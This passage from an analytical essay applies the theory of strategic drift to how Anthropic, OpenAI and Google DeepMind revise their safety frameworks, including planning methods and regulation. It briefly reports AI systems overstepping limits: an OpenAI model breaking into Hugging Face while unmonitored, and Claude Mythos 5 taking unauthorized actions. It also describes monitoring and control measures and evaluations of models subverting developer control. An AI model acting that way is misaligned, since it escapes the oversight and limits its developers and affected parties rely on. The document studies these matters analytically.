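|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 25 | 125 | 168 |
| Effect of past success on persistence | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Effect of persistence on the later change in performance | −0.82 | −0.13 | −0.74 |

These effects are standardized, so 0.83 means that an airline whose past performance was one standard deviation higher tended to be 0.83 standard deviations more persistent, after allowing for its size, the variety of its business and any recent change of chief executive. The −0.13 for trucking was only borderline statistically significant.

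The experiment also suggests how success produces persistence. Successful students were more satisfied and more confident in the old strategy and in themselves, and they set higher goals. They bought about as much information as the others, but less of it from executives who had criticized their decisions. When Audia and colleagues controlled for these differences, the effect of past success on persistence fell from 0.40 to a statistically insignificant 0.12.

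Students generally agreed that the regulator had made decisions affecting the whole industry, and those who agreed more strongly were no less likely to persist, so ignorance of the change can't explain the result. Like the Rock Island's managers, students could notice that conditions had changed and still carry on as before.

The study isolates the effect of past success better than the railroad or Polaroid cases do, but not completely. The more successful students had received more detailed strategic advice at the start, so they may have persisted partly because someone they trusted had told them what to do, and not only because it had worked.

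The evidence linking persistence to decline is weaker. The experiment's designers wrote the formulas so that the old strategy would stop working, which meant students who kept using it were bound to do worse. In the company records, the researchers measured decline as later performance minus earlier performance. Unusually profitable companies would tend to decline on this measure whatever they did, and they were also the more persistent ones. The analysis of decline did not adjust for this. Among the trucking companies, the later change in performance correlated much more strongly with past performance (−0.44) than with persistence (−0.12).

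### Estate agents in a falling market

The railroad study inferred beliefs from letters, and the Polaroid researchers reconstructed them from one company's history. Hodgkinson (1997), in *Cognitive Inertia in a Turbulent Market*, instead questioned people directly while their market was changing. He asked British estate agents twice, 12 to 18 months apart, how they saw the differences between some 20 types of estate agency. The property market fell significantly in between, but the agents' mental maps of their competition remained stable.

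Hodgkinson uses the term cognitive inertia for the danger that people may depend so much on their picture of the competition that they notice changes too late to adapt well. The study isolates the stability of the beliefs themselves, without relying on success, a particular business model or managers' accounts from after the outcome was known.

It is less clear that the agents should have changed their maps. A slump reduces sales for almost everyone, but it needn't change which agencies are similar or who competes with whom, so an agent could be aware of the slump and still describe the competition in the same way. Twelve to 18 months is also short compared with the six years or more that the North Western took to revise its explanations. The stable maps are good evidence that such beliefs can survive a shock, but weaker evidence that the beliefs were wrong.

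Hodgkinson worries that people will fail to notice a change, whereas Barr and colleagues describe how the Rock Island's managers noticed a change and explained it away. Better information would help with the first problem but might do little for the second.

### Escalation of commitment and mission drift

Strategic drift differs from escalation of commitment, a pattern that the psychologist Barry Staw and colleagues studied, though people sometimes confuse the two. In escalation, people invest more in a choice that is already failing. They may not want to admit a mistake, and they hope that conditions will improve. Audia and colleagues point out that persistence after success depends on the opposite expectation, that conditions will stay the same. For example, a manager who puts more money into a loss-making factory to justify having built it is escalating, while one who builds another factory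 because the last five made money may be drifting.

A new manager who didn't choose the failing project has no mistake to hide, so escalation should weaken. Drift may continue, because the newcomer learns the same assumptions as everyone else. Managers at Foster Brothers described staff who had absorbed the company's ways as "Fosterized". Drift can also lead to escalation, because once it has caused losses, the executives responsible for the old strategy have a reputation to defend.

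Mission drift is a change in an organization's goals. A charity that set out to lend to the poorest families drifts from its mission if it gradually moves to wealthier customers because they are more likely to repay. In strategic drift, the goal can stay the same while the way of pursuing it goes out of date. Sammut-Bonnici contrasts strategic drift with the related idea of "mission creep", in which an organization gradually widens its original scope.

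A company can correct one kind of drift by accepting the other. If the regional newspaper had put advertising first, as its younger managers wanted, it might have suited its market better, but some of its journalists would surely have said it had abandoned its mission.

### Why failed companies can mislead

Many of the best-known cases were studied because the company had failed or was in trouble, which makes it hard to tell how dangerous persistence is. Suppose 100 companies keep their old strategy through a difficult period, and 20 of them fail. A researcher who studies only those 20 will find persistence in every case but miss the 80 companies that persisted and survived. The railroad study partly avoids this problem by including a survivor, though Barr and colleagues already knew which railroad had survived when they chose the pair.

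Researchers also often identify a company's paradigm after its strategy has failed. Managers at Foster Brothers described their culture only after profits had fallen, when they had good reason to pick out the beliefs that looked mistaken. This can make the theory too easy to confirm. If a company doesn't change, researchers can say its paradigm held it back. If it changes and fails, they can say the changes stayed within the paradigm, and if it changes and succeeds, they can say the paradigm shifted. To test the theory properly, researchers have to record managers' beliefs before they know the result, as Hodgkinson did.

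*Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) found limited evidence of inertia in the half-century before Kodak's 2012 bankruptcy, although the company is a standard example of one that clung to film. Kodak invested heavily in research, sold several digital products, bought promising companies and, from the 1980s, ran separate business units for digital technology. The study drew on internal documents as well as public filings, so this is stronger evidence than an account written to explain the bankruptcy. Failure can therefore be misleading, since a company can see a change coming, try hard to adapt and still fail, perhaps because the new business is less profitable or its rivals are better at it.

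### When it is reasonable to wait

Managers may also be right to change their minds slowly, even if a critic could later call it denial, because one bad year is weak evidence that a market has changed for good. Suppose managers start out 90% sure that the market hasn't changed, and bad years come 30% of the time in an unchanged market and 60% of the time in a changed one. Each bad year then halves the odds that the market is unchanged (0.3/0.6). The managers' confidence should fall to 82% after one bad year, 69% after two and 53% after three. It takes a fourth bad year in a row to make a change more likely than not.

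In real drift, managers explain each bad year by something equally likely in either kind of market, such as the weather. The ratio is then 1 instead of one half, so their confidence stays at 90% however many bad years they have. Careful and closed-minded managers can both be slow to change course, so a better test than the delay alone is whether their confidence fell as the evidence built up. At the Rock Island, concern about competition faded from the shareholder letters while profits were falling. That is hard to explain as careful waiting, although executives may have been more worried in private.

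Changing too readily can also harm an organization. Audia and colleagues note that persistence usually helps in a stable market, because people get better at their work and see more clearly which actions succeed. Barr and colleagues warn that managers who fear missing a change may react to one that isn't there, wasting time and talent. Ide (2021), writing for IESE Business School, adds that "hyper-paranoid" companies can exhaust their employees' motivation by pursuing every possible innovation.

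## Why AI developers revise their assumptions late, and when they do not

Anthropic took a year to replace its safety policy, even though the employee in charge of the rewrite thought the policy was distorting the company's work every day. OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its own safety policy 11 days after admitting that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. If strategic drift explains how AI developers behave, it has to explain both the slow revision and the quick one.

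### What it costs to admit crossing a threshold

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would probably have forced the company into a long pause. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the people who assessed risk knew such a finding could badly damage the company, and he thought it would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track.

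Karnofsky doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. He is a single witness, and he cited the pressure as a reason to remove the promise. Still, employees don't often volunteer that their company's risk assessments were under pressure, so his admission deserves some weight.

Anthropic's decisions offer a rough way to check whether the consequences of crossing a threshold affect its judgment. If they do, we would expect Anthropic to be more willing to act as though it has crossed a threshold when doing so imposes little burden.

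| Date | Threshold | What crossing it would require | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Helping novices with biological and similar weapons | ASL-3 protections, at reasonable cost | Activated them without proof of danger |
| February 2026 | Automating entry-level AI research | A written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models | Found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but published a report on sabotage risk anyway |
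| February 2026 | Dramatically faster AI research, or major help to state weapons programs | Probably a long pause | Dropped the promise to pause before reaching either |
| November 2026 | Dramatically faster AI research, as redefined | Few new obligations | Announced that it had met the threshold |

Anthropic admitted that ruling out the entry-level threshold had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it wrote the report instead of relying on those assessments alone. Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer triggered a pause. Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold.

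But its models had improved a lot by then, the threshold had a new definition, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such things. Four decisions at one company are too few to separate these influences.

A company can also make crossing a threshold less burdensome by changing the safeguard it triggers. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that large numbers of novices were more likely to get dangerous help through a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions, than through stolen weights. It added that few employees would be capable of the theft.

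That argument is sound within limits, but Anthropic made the argument just as it had to meet the standard. According to Karnofsky, some people had believed the company was trying to stop even technical employees with authorized access to the weights. He thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time available.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is harder to reconcile with the idea that unwelcome consequences distort judgment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model and paused work for that reason. A company determined to avoid a delay would have looked for a way to rule them out. However, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so a wrong denial could easily have hurt the company more than a delay.

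### A year to change a promise

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite the next month. The company published it on February 24, 2026. "I wish it had been a lot faster," he wrote.

Anthropic could revise the policy quickly when less was at stake. It published two smaller revisions while Karnofsky was arguing for the large one, and both kept the promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. When readers pointed out two unclear passages in the large revision, Anthropic clarified them in just over five weeks. The current policy requires the board to approve any change, large or small, so the approval process alone probably doesn't explain why the large revision took a year.

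Some of the time must have gone into designing the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Karnofsky also blames how people saw the old promise. He had always thought of the policy as a first version, but others treated it as a "sacred cow" and any loosening as dishonorable. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected this. The rewrite did attract unwelcome attention, including from the computer games magazine PC Gamer, which published *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

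This is fairly good evidence that a public promise slowed the revision, though it comes from one person who doesn't break down how the year was spent. It is less clear that the delay was a mistake. People value a promise because the company can't easily drop it, and Karnofsky himself wants some friction, though "somewhat less" than there was.

Public promises also make safety rules harder to loosen than to tighten, because few people outside a company will accuse it of breaking its word when it makes its rules stricter. If these promises are the main cause of delay, we would expect developers to tighten their rules more quickly than they loosen them.

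Under the strategic drift explanation, insiders had also stopped questioning the promise, and some testimony supports this. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka recalls telling Anthropic employees, online and at events, that the company could not protect itself against state-backed hackers and would change its rules before it had to. By his account, they dismissed the warning and told him to defer to Jason Clinton, who they said considered the goal achievable. Habryka wrote this after the rewrite had proved him right, but he named another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who he thought could confirm his earlier complaints.

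Yet at least one supporter of the original idea, Karnofsky, already shared the doubt in 2023. He thought that a company could not protect its weights from states if transformative AI came very soon. He supported the goal anyway because he expected companies to push back on targets they couldn't meet, and hoped they would eventually "figure something out". The employees Habryka spoke to were relying on their security expert. Both Karnofsky and the employees seem to have left the objection to someone better placed to make it.

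Once Anthropic began preparing for ASL-4, the problem was obvious to Karnofsky, who saw two options. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or they could improve security gradually and hope that regulation or slow AI progress would postpone the deadline. The gradual option resembles how the Rock Island railroad relied on a merger it didn't control for its recovery, because in both cases people knew about the problem but depended on somebody else to solve it.

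### When a low estimate means that nobody is watching

OpenAI underestimated one of its models, and that low forecast kept it from collecting the evidence that would have shown the forecast was wrong. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had used its forecast to decide what to monitor.

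OpenAI responded with a broader rule that now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity for every token, or fragment of text, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. The rule still depends on an estimate, because someone has to decide whether a new model is as capable as Sol, but a mistake now matters only for models below that level.

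Anthropic looked for danger, but its biology tests gave ambiguous results and, as Zinner noted, it warned investors that it might be late to detect an acceleration in AI research. Weak measurement is the best-supported cause considered here, because both companies admitted to it and had little to gain by doing so.

It explains only some of the late revisions, though. Developers could see that governments were moving slowly without running any experiments. Karnofsky points out that the first policy appeared when the prospects for strong regulation were near their peak, a few months after leading AI researchers began warning publicly of catastrophe and shortly before a British AI safety summit and a US executive order. Expecting further progress was reasonable then, but Anthropic kept that assumption until February 2026, long after newspapers had reported the evidence against it.

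### Anthropic's founding theory

Some assumptions are hard to give up because a company was built on them. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei explains that he and others founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful developer could make the whole industry safer. He calls the resulting competition to copy good practices a "Race to the Top".

Amodei says the theory works better for the leading company, although he admits that leading also speeds up the field. So leading reduces risk only if the benefit of the extra influence outweighs the harm of the extra speed, and Amodei estimates neither. He adds in a footnote that the theory still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the case for being first.

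Anthropic has changed what it does but kept its theory of change. In June 2026, it argued that a company pausing alone would only change who led (Quartz, 2026). By early September, it had revealed that, after two incidents in late July, it paused training some unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In November, Anthropic announced further delays. Amodei now believes that developers must slow down, but writes that "our theory of change remains the same today".

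Johnson would expect this. The company keeps its central belief, that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front, and adjusts its pace, which that belief allows. But a company would do the same if the belief were true. A refusal to consider what might refute the belief would be better evidence of drift, and Anthropic's record on that is mixed. Amodei has said what would make Anthropic stop building AI, but not what would convince him that leading does more harm than good.

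Anthropic also has a financial reason to keep the belief, since the models that keep it in front also bring in its revenue. Karnofsky says openly that Anthropic should balance risk reduction against business needs in a fairly normal way, because a company that gave business almost no weight would fall behind and nobody would copy its practices. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". Both statements may be accurate, but they don't show whether the founders would still hold the belief if it were bad for business.

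Accounts from former staff suggest a lack of resources more than mistaken beliefs. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he complained about computing power and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing priorities, and a company can neglect safety work even when its forecasts are accurate. Testimony from someone who had unsuccessfully argued inside a company for revising a forecast would be better evidence of drift.

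A later dispute at OpenAI is similarly limited as evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI broke up the group best placed to notice that its framework was out of date, and did so in the same month as the Hugging Face attack. Even so, a reorganization could have many causes.

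### Eleven revisions at three developers

The table below compares the main changes to written rules, including two that OpenAI has announced but not yet finished. The delay is measured from the date of the evidence the developer cited, where that evidence has a date. Google DeepMind's assumptions are inferred from the rules it changed.

| Developer and date | Assumption that changed | Evidence cited | Delay | Effect on commitments |
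|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Staff can test thoroughly every three months and measure a sixfold buffer | A year of experience | Up to 13 months | Looser testing rules; new threshold for AI research |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A fixed testing interval is useful, and safeguards need not depend on rivals | No single event | Unknown | Looser on both; new measures against deceptive models |
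| Anthropic, March 2025 | Dangerous abilities arrive in distinct levels | An argument, not an event | Unknown | New thresholds; no promise to define the next level early |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Models are safe to deploy because of their limitations | The prospect of stronger models | Unknown | Looser testing schedule; new competitor clause |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security must stop most sophisticated insiders | Analysis of likely attacks | Unknown | Looser |
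| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Existing definitions single out the most serious threats | No single event | Unknown | More precise definitions and fuller risk assessment |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Thresholds will be clear and governments will help | Ambiguous biology results and slow government action | Nine months from activating ASL-3; a year from Karnofsky's first push | Looser on pausing; stricter on reporting |
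| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Critical thresholds alone give enough warning | No single event | Unknown | Stricter |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | April's definition of accelerated research covers every case | A case that came up in discussion | Up to three months | Narrower threshold |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Rules written mostly in 2023 suit current models | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking abilities | Weeks from the attack; 11 days from the warning about Astra | Stricter in practice; rewrite announced |
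| OpenAI, September 2026 | Frontier training can continue without a structured safety argument | Recent experience | About two months, if the attack prompted it | Stricter, but not yet a formal rule |

Anthropic's October 2024 revision was more mixed than the changes to its testing rules suggest. The company admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late, had left basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model out of some of them, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the promised buffer. It then relaxed the rules on timing and the buffer. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first chosen required them.

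Google DeepMind's framework moved in the other direction in some respects. Google DeepMind (2024) covered four areas of risk: autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research. The February 2025 version added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that differ from its developers' (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company sharpened its definitions of critical capabilities in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and added "tracked" levels in some areas in April 2026.

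These tracked levels are lower than the critical ones, so a model reaches them sooner. Google also raised its security standard for three types of dangerous capability, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the April version an improvement but found it still relied on the company's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

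Only five of the eleven rows have even a rough delay. Of those five changes, the two that may have taken about a year loosened important promises, while OpenAI's two quick changes made its rules stricter. One would expect this pattern if public promises delay loosening more than they delay tightening.

However, the comparison makes OpenAI look quicker than it was, because its delay is counted from the date of the attack. OpenAI responded within weeks, but its forecast of the model's abilities was already wrong before the attack began, and most of the framework it decided to rewrite was more than two and a half years old. Anthropic's evidence built up gradually, so its delay includes months in which a sensible person might still have been undecided.

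The quick responses were also mostly changes in practice. A developer can stop a training run with one decision, but writing a rule for future runs takes longer. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify this.

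### Where strategic drift fits badly

Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years, so it does not appear resistant to change. Johnson's theory can still explain this, since it predicts many small changes around a fixed belief, and the three revisions before February 2026 did leave Anthropic's hope for government help in place. But if both frequent and rare revisions count as drift, the number of revisions can't show whether drift occurred. That depends on whether a developer kept a particular assumption despite evidence against it.

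AI companies' leaders also expected rapid progress. Managers in the classic cases believed that the market would stay much the same, whereas Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that powerful AI could arrive within two years. Its mistake was to expect governments to keep up with such fast change.

A bigger difference is that falling sales do not alert AI developers to bad safety assumptions. Foster Brothers lost customers when it misjudged fashion, but an AI company can misjudge how dangerous its models are while its revenue multiplies. If Audia and colleagues are right about success, that growth may make its managers more confident. For OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack played roughly the role that falling profits play in Johnson's account. OpenAI made a limited revision in 2025, suffered a public failure in 2026 and then announced a rewrite, which is closer to Johnson's sequence than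 anything that happened at Anthropic.

Karnofsky only partly resembles the outsiders who often lead a break with the past. He began pushing for radical change a month after joining Anthropic full-time, but he had already advised the company for months and had helped develop the idea behind the old policy. Anthropic's existing leaders also approved the change without the crisis one would expect from Johnson's theory.

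### Commercial interest or reasonable learning

A simpler explanation is that companies change their rules when the rules become expensive. If commercial interest drives the changes, developers will loosen a promise shortly before it would cost them money, and tighten one when doing so costs little or when an accident has made carelessness expensive. If developers are learning reasonably, they will loosen or tighten promises as the evidence changes, with longer delays where the evidence is weak.

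The timing of two Anthropic revisions fits the commercial explanation. Anthropic narrowed the list of insiders in the month it had to meet the standard, and it dropped the promise to pause when its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. But learning could produce the same timing, because people examine a rule most closely, and find its flaws, when they are about to apply it.

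Neither financial self-interest nor a response to evidence easily explains the year-long delay. If Anthropic had cared only about money, it would have dropped an expensive promise sooner. Karnofsky thought the policy's main weakness had long been known, so he would not have needed a year to change it if the company had simply followed the evidence. The most likely reason for the delay is Anthropic's concern for its reputation for keeping promises. That reputation also has commercial value, so this doesn't rule out a subtler kind of self-interest.

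Stricter rules adopted without an accident to prompt them would be evidence that developers are learning. Google DeepMind added its tracked levels in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face attack, and in the same month Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. These changes are only modest evidence, because nobody outside the companies knows how much either one had to give up. Anthropic's six-week training delay is stronger evidence, since Amodei said no security incident had caused it.

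The direction of the changes does little to show whether commercial interest or learning drove them. Anthropic loosened three burdensome rules: testing every three months, guarding against most insiders, and pausing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company driven by commercial interest would loosen such a rule in 90% of revisions, and a company that was learning would do so in 60%, because burdensome rules are often badly designed. Three loosened rules then multiply the odds in favor of commercial interest by (0.9/0.6)³, or about 3.4. A reader who initially gave that explanation a 50% probability would raise it to 77%.

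If the learning company would loosen such rules 80% of the time, the same reader would reach only 59%. The result depends on how many burdensome rules were bad, which Karnofsky and his critics disagree about. The calculation also treats the three decisions as independent, although one company made them all.

The table shows that developers don't only loosen their rules and don't always revise them late. It doesn't show why they made each revision, and they may have had several motives for the same one. Karnofsky could be right that the old policy was badly designed even if some of his colleagues supported the change because it was good for business.

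### The most open company looks the slowest

Anyone can calculate Anthropic's delay because Karnofsky published the month in which he began to push for change. Anthropic also lists its revisions with dates and usually reasons, and it admitted that some tests were three days late. Each disclosure gives critics another mistake to count, while a company that kept its internal arguments private would appear to have had no such arguments.

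Google DeepMind explained its first three frameworks in press releases but published the fourth, in April 2026, without one. The first version aimed to test models each time effective compute grew sixfold, and the second dropped that interval. The table does not show whether anyone at DeepMind had argued against the interval before then, or for how long.

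## Ways to state assumptions and force their review

A developer that writes down its assumptions and decides in advance what would make it reconsider them has less room to put off reviewing them. It also leaves a record that outsiders can check. Military and business planners have developed methods for stating and reviewing assumptions over several decades.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which has to plan decades ahead. James Dewar, Carl Builder and colleagues described the method in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). Planners start from an existing plan and look for beliefs about the future that could make it fail if they are wrong. The last column below illustrates the five steps using Anthropic's 2023 policy.

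| Step | What planners do | Applied to Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Find the important assumptions | List the beliefs whose failure would force a major change of plan | Governments will help with the hardest safeguards |
| Find the vulnerable ones | Ask which could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime | Legislators may lose interest, or act too late |
| Choose signposts | Pick events or measurements that would show an assumption weakening | No government has started work on the strongest security two years before models may need it |
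| Take shaping actions | Act now to help the assumption hold | Lobby for regulation |
| Take hedging actions | Act now to prepare for its failure | Keep enough money in reserve to survive a pause |

Anthropic had the hedge at first but later dropped it. It had no signpost, because the policy set no date by which a lack of government help would count as evidence against the plan, so nobody had to reopen the question at any particular time.

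The first step is the hardest because people rarely list what they take for granted. Planners can go through a plan action by action and ask what would have to be true for each action to make sense. Outsiders may do this better than the people who wrote the plan because, as Johnson said, insiders find their own paradigm too obvious to mention.

A written assumption also does little good unless some action depends on it. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025). Seven months later, the company was not monitoring the research model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

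### Shell and the three miracles

In scenario planning, an organization describes several possible futures and works out how it would fare in each. Pierre Wack, who led this work at the oil company Shell, explained it in two articles for the Harvard Business Review in 1985.

Shell's first scenarios, in 1971, combined obvious uncertainties into a range of outcomes. Managers already knew about these uncertainties, so the scenarios didn't help them decide anything. Wack's team then studied what the oil-producing countries would want. Some of these countries earned more than they could usefully spend, which gave them a good reason to leave oil in the ground.

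Most managers still expected plentiful cheap oil and steady growth to continue, so the planners worked out what that future would require. Companies would have to find enormous new reserves very quickly. Producing countries would have to keep pumping oil to suit their customers, even when they had no use for the money. And nothing could go wrong in a system with almost no spare capacity. Wack called these three conditions miracles. In late 1973, war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers cut their output, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

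The exercise is useful because it makes people defend the future they already expect. It could also have been applied to Anthropic's 2023 policy, which depended on decisive tests, agreement about what they meant, and timely government action. However, Wack was describing his own team's success, and he admitted that giving managers good scenarios wasn't enough to change how they thought.

### A management team that avoided the choice

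In *Confronting Strategic Inertia in a Top Management Team* (2002), Gerard Hodgkinson, who had studied the estate agents, and George Wright reported their own failure as consultants to a company whose executives had agreed to a scenario exercise.

The scenarios showed the executives that their current strategy was risky, but also suggested that the alternatives were risky, and the team couldn't see a good way out. Hodgkinson and Wright explain what happened next with a theory from the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. People who see serious danger in every option, and have lost hope of finding a better one, tend to avoid the decision. They delay, pass responsibility to someone else, or talk up their current course. The executives did all three, and Hodgkinson and Wright thought that the chief executive's behavior made the avoidance worse.

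This is one case, and the consultants who ran the exercise had an obvious reason to blame the client. But it fits Karnofsky's account of working under a policy in which an unwelcome finding could have meant a pause lasting years. If people must either deny a problem or accept a disastrous outcome, they will probably deny it. Whoever designs a review therefore needs to prepare a response that the company could realistically carry out.

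### What the law requires developers to forecast

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to creating a legal duty to forecast. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. It must justify the estimate and state the underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

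Developers leave this kind of forecast out of their voluntary frameworks. But the estimate goes into the full framework that a company gives to the EU's AI Office, and the code requires the company to publish at most a summary. OpenAI's public summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but doesn't estimate when a model will reach the next tier. If OpenAI has given the AI Office an estimate, outsiders can't score its accuracy. The nearest public equivalent is Anthropic's statement that its systems might dramatically speed up research "as soon as early 2027", which gives an earliest date but no range or probability.

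The duty to forecast the next tier may already have ended for cyberattacks, because a company whose model is in the top tier has no next tier to forecast unless it defines one. OpenAI's top tier for cyberattacks describes almost the same abilities as the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, 25 days after the company warned that it might. That warning was a useful public forecast because OpenAI named the model and the threshold, and soon reported the result.

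OpenAI also promises to document the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. Those conditions could serve as signposts, though the framework doesn't commit the company to publishing them or assign anyone to watch for them. Every six months, OpenAI will decide whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. That exception depends on another forecast, and if the release slips, the old report may stay in place longer than intended.

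California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the European estimate. It requires large developers to describe how they set and assess thresholds and the criteria for updating their frameworks. They must review the frameworks at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, amended to follow the Californian law closely, doesn't require dated forecasts either. This fits the observation in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) that the few governance frameworks governments have set up for general-purpose AI focus largely on transparency and risk assessment.

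SB 53 may discourage precise forecasts. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A violation is much easier to prove when the rule contains a number than when it says the company will act "as appropriate".

### Scoring twelve frameworks

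That vagueness is already common. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They explained each of the 780 scores and suggested improvements.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

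| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve most in governance, where they can copy one another and older industries. Risk analysis requires a developer to state how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it had exceeded that level. Even the best practices combined would score only 39% in this area. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

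*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell whether it has kept its word. If a company writes in its framework that it "may consider" a pause when a model crosses a threshold, it keeps its promise whether it pauses or carries on. When companies revise their frameworks without publishing their reasons, outsiders also struggle to tell sensible adaptation from a weakening of standards.

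The scores shouldn't be taken as a measure of safety, because they cover only what companies have written, and a commitment earns credit whether or not it is good. The benchmark also comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and a developer could reasonably object that nuclear engineers' practices don't all suit AI. But these objections hardly weaken the point about vague wording, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks.

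### Reviews of Risk Reports

An outside reviewer can sometimes see information that the public can't, but may examine only a safety decision and not the forecasts behind it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its assumptions easier to review than most such documents do, because its section on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims with arguments for each. One supporting argument is that Anthropic's experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That argument holds only if new models resemble old ones in the relevant ways. Anthropic lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the section's limitations, which gives reviewers a stated assumption to challenge.

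In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If limited ability keeps the risk low, the conclusion will stop holding as the models improve, and the forecast of how fast they improve can be used to estimate when.

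Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither. For the review of the section on automated research, published 16 days later, METR had much wider access and the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything Anthropic had redacted. This review examined a forecast directly, because METR had to estimate the normal pace of progress to judge whether Anthropic had doubled it.

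As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic's policy rarely requires such reviews, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request them. An outside reviewer also checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that every test happened on time without considering whether the timetable still made sense.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and so should be able to see its internal forecasts. Amodei made embedding evaluators the first step of his plan for slowing AI development and committed Anthropic to it unilaterally. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

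On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named its first four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot fell short, but praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it.

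| Evaluator | What it will examine | Scale or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
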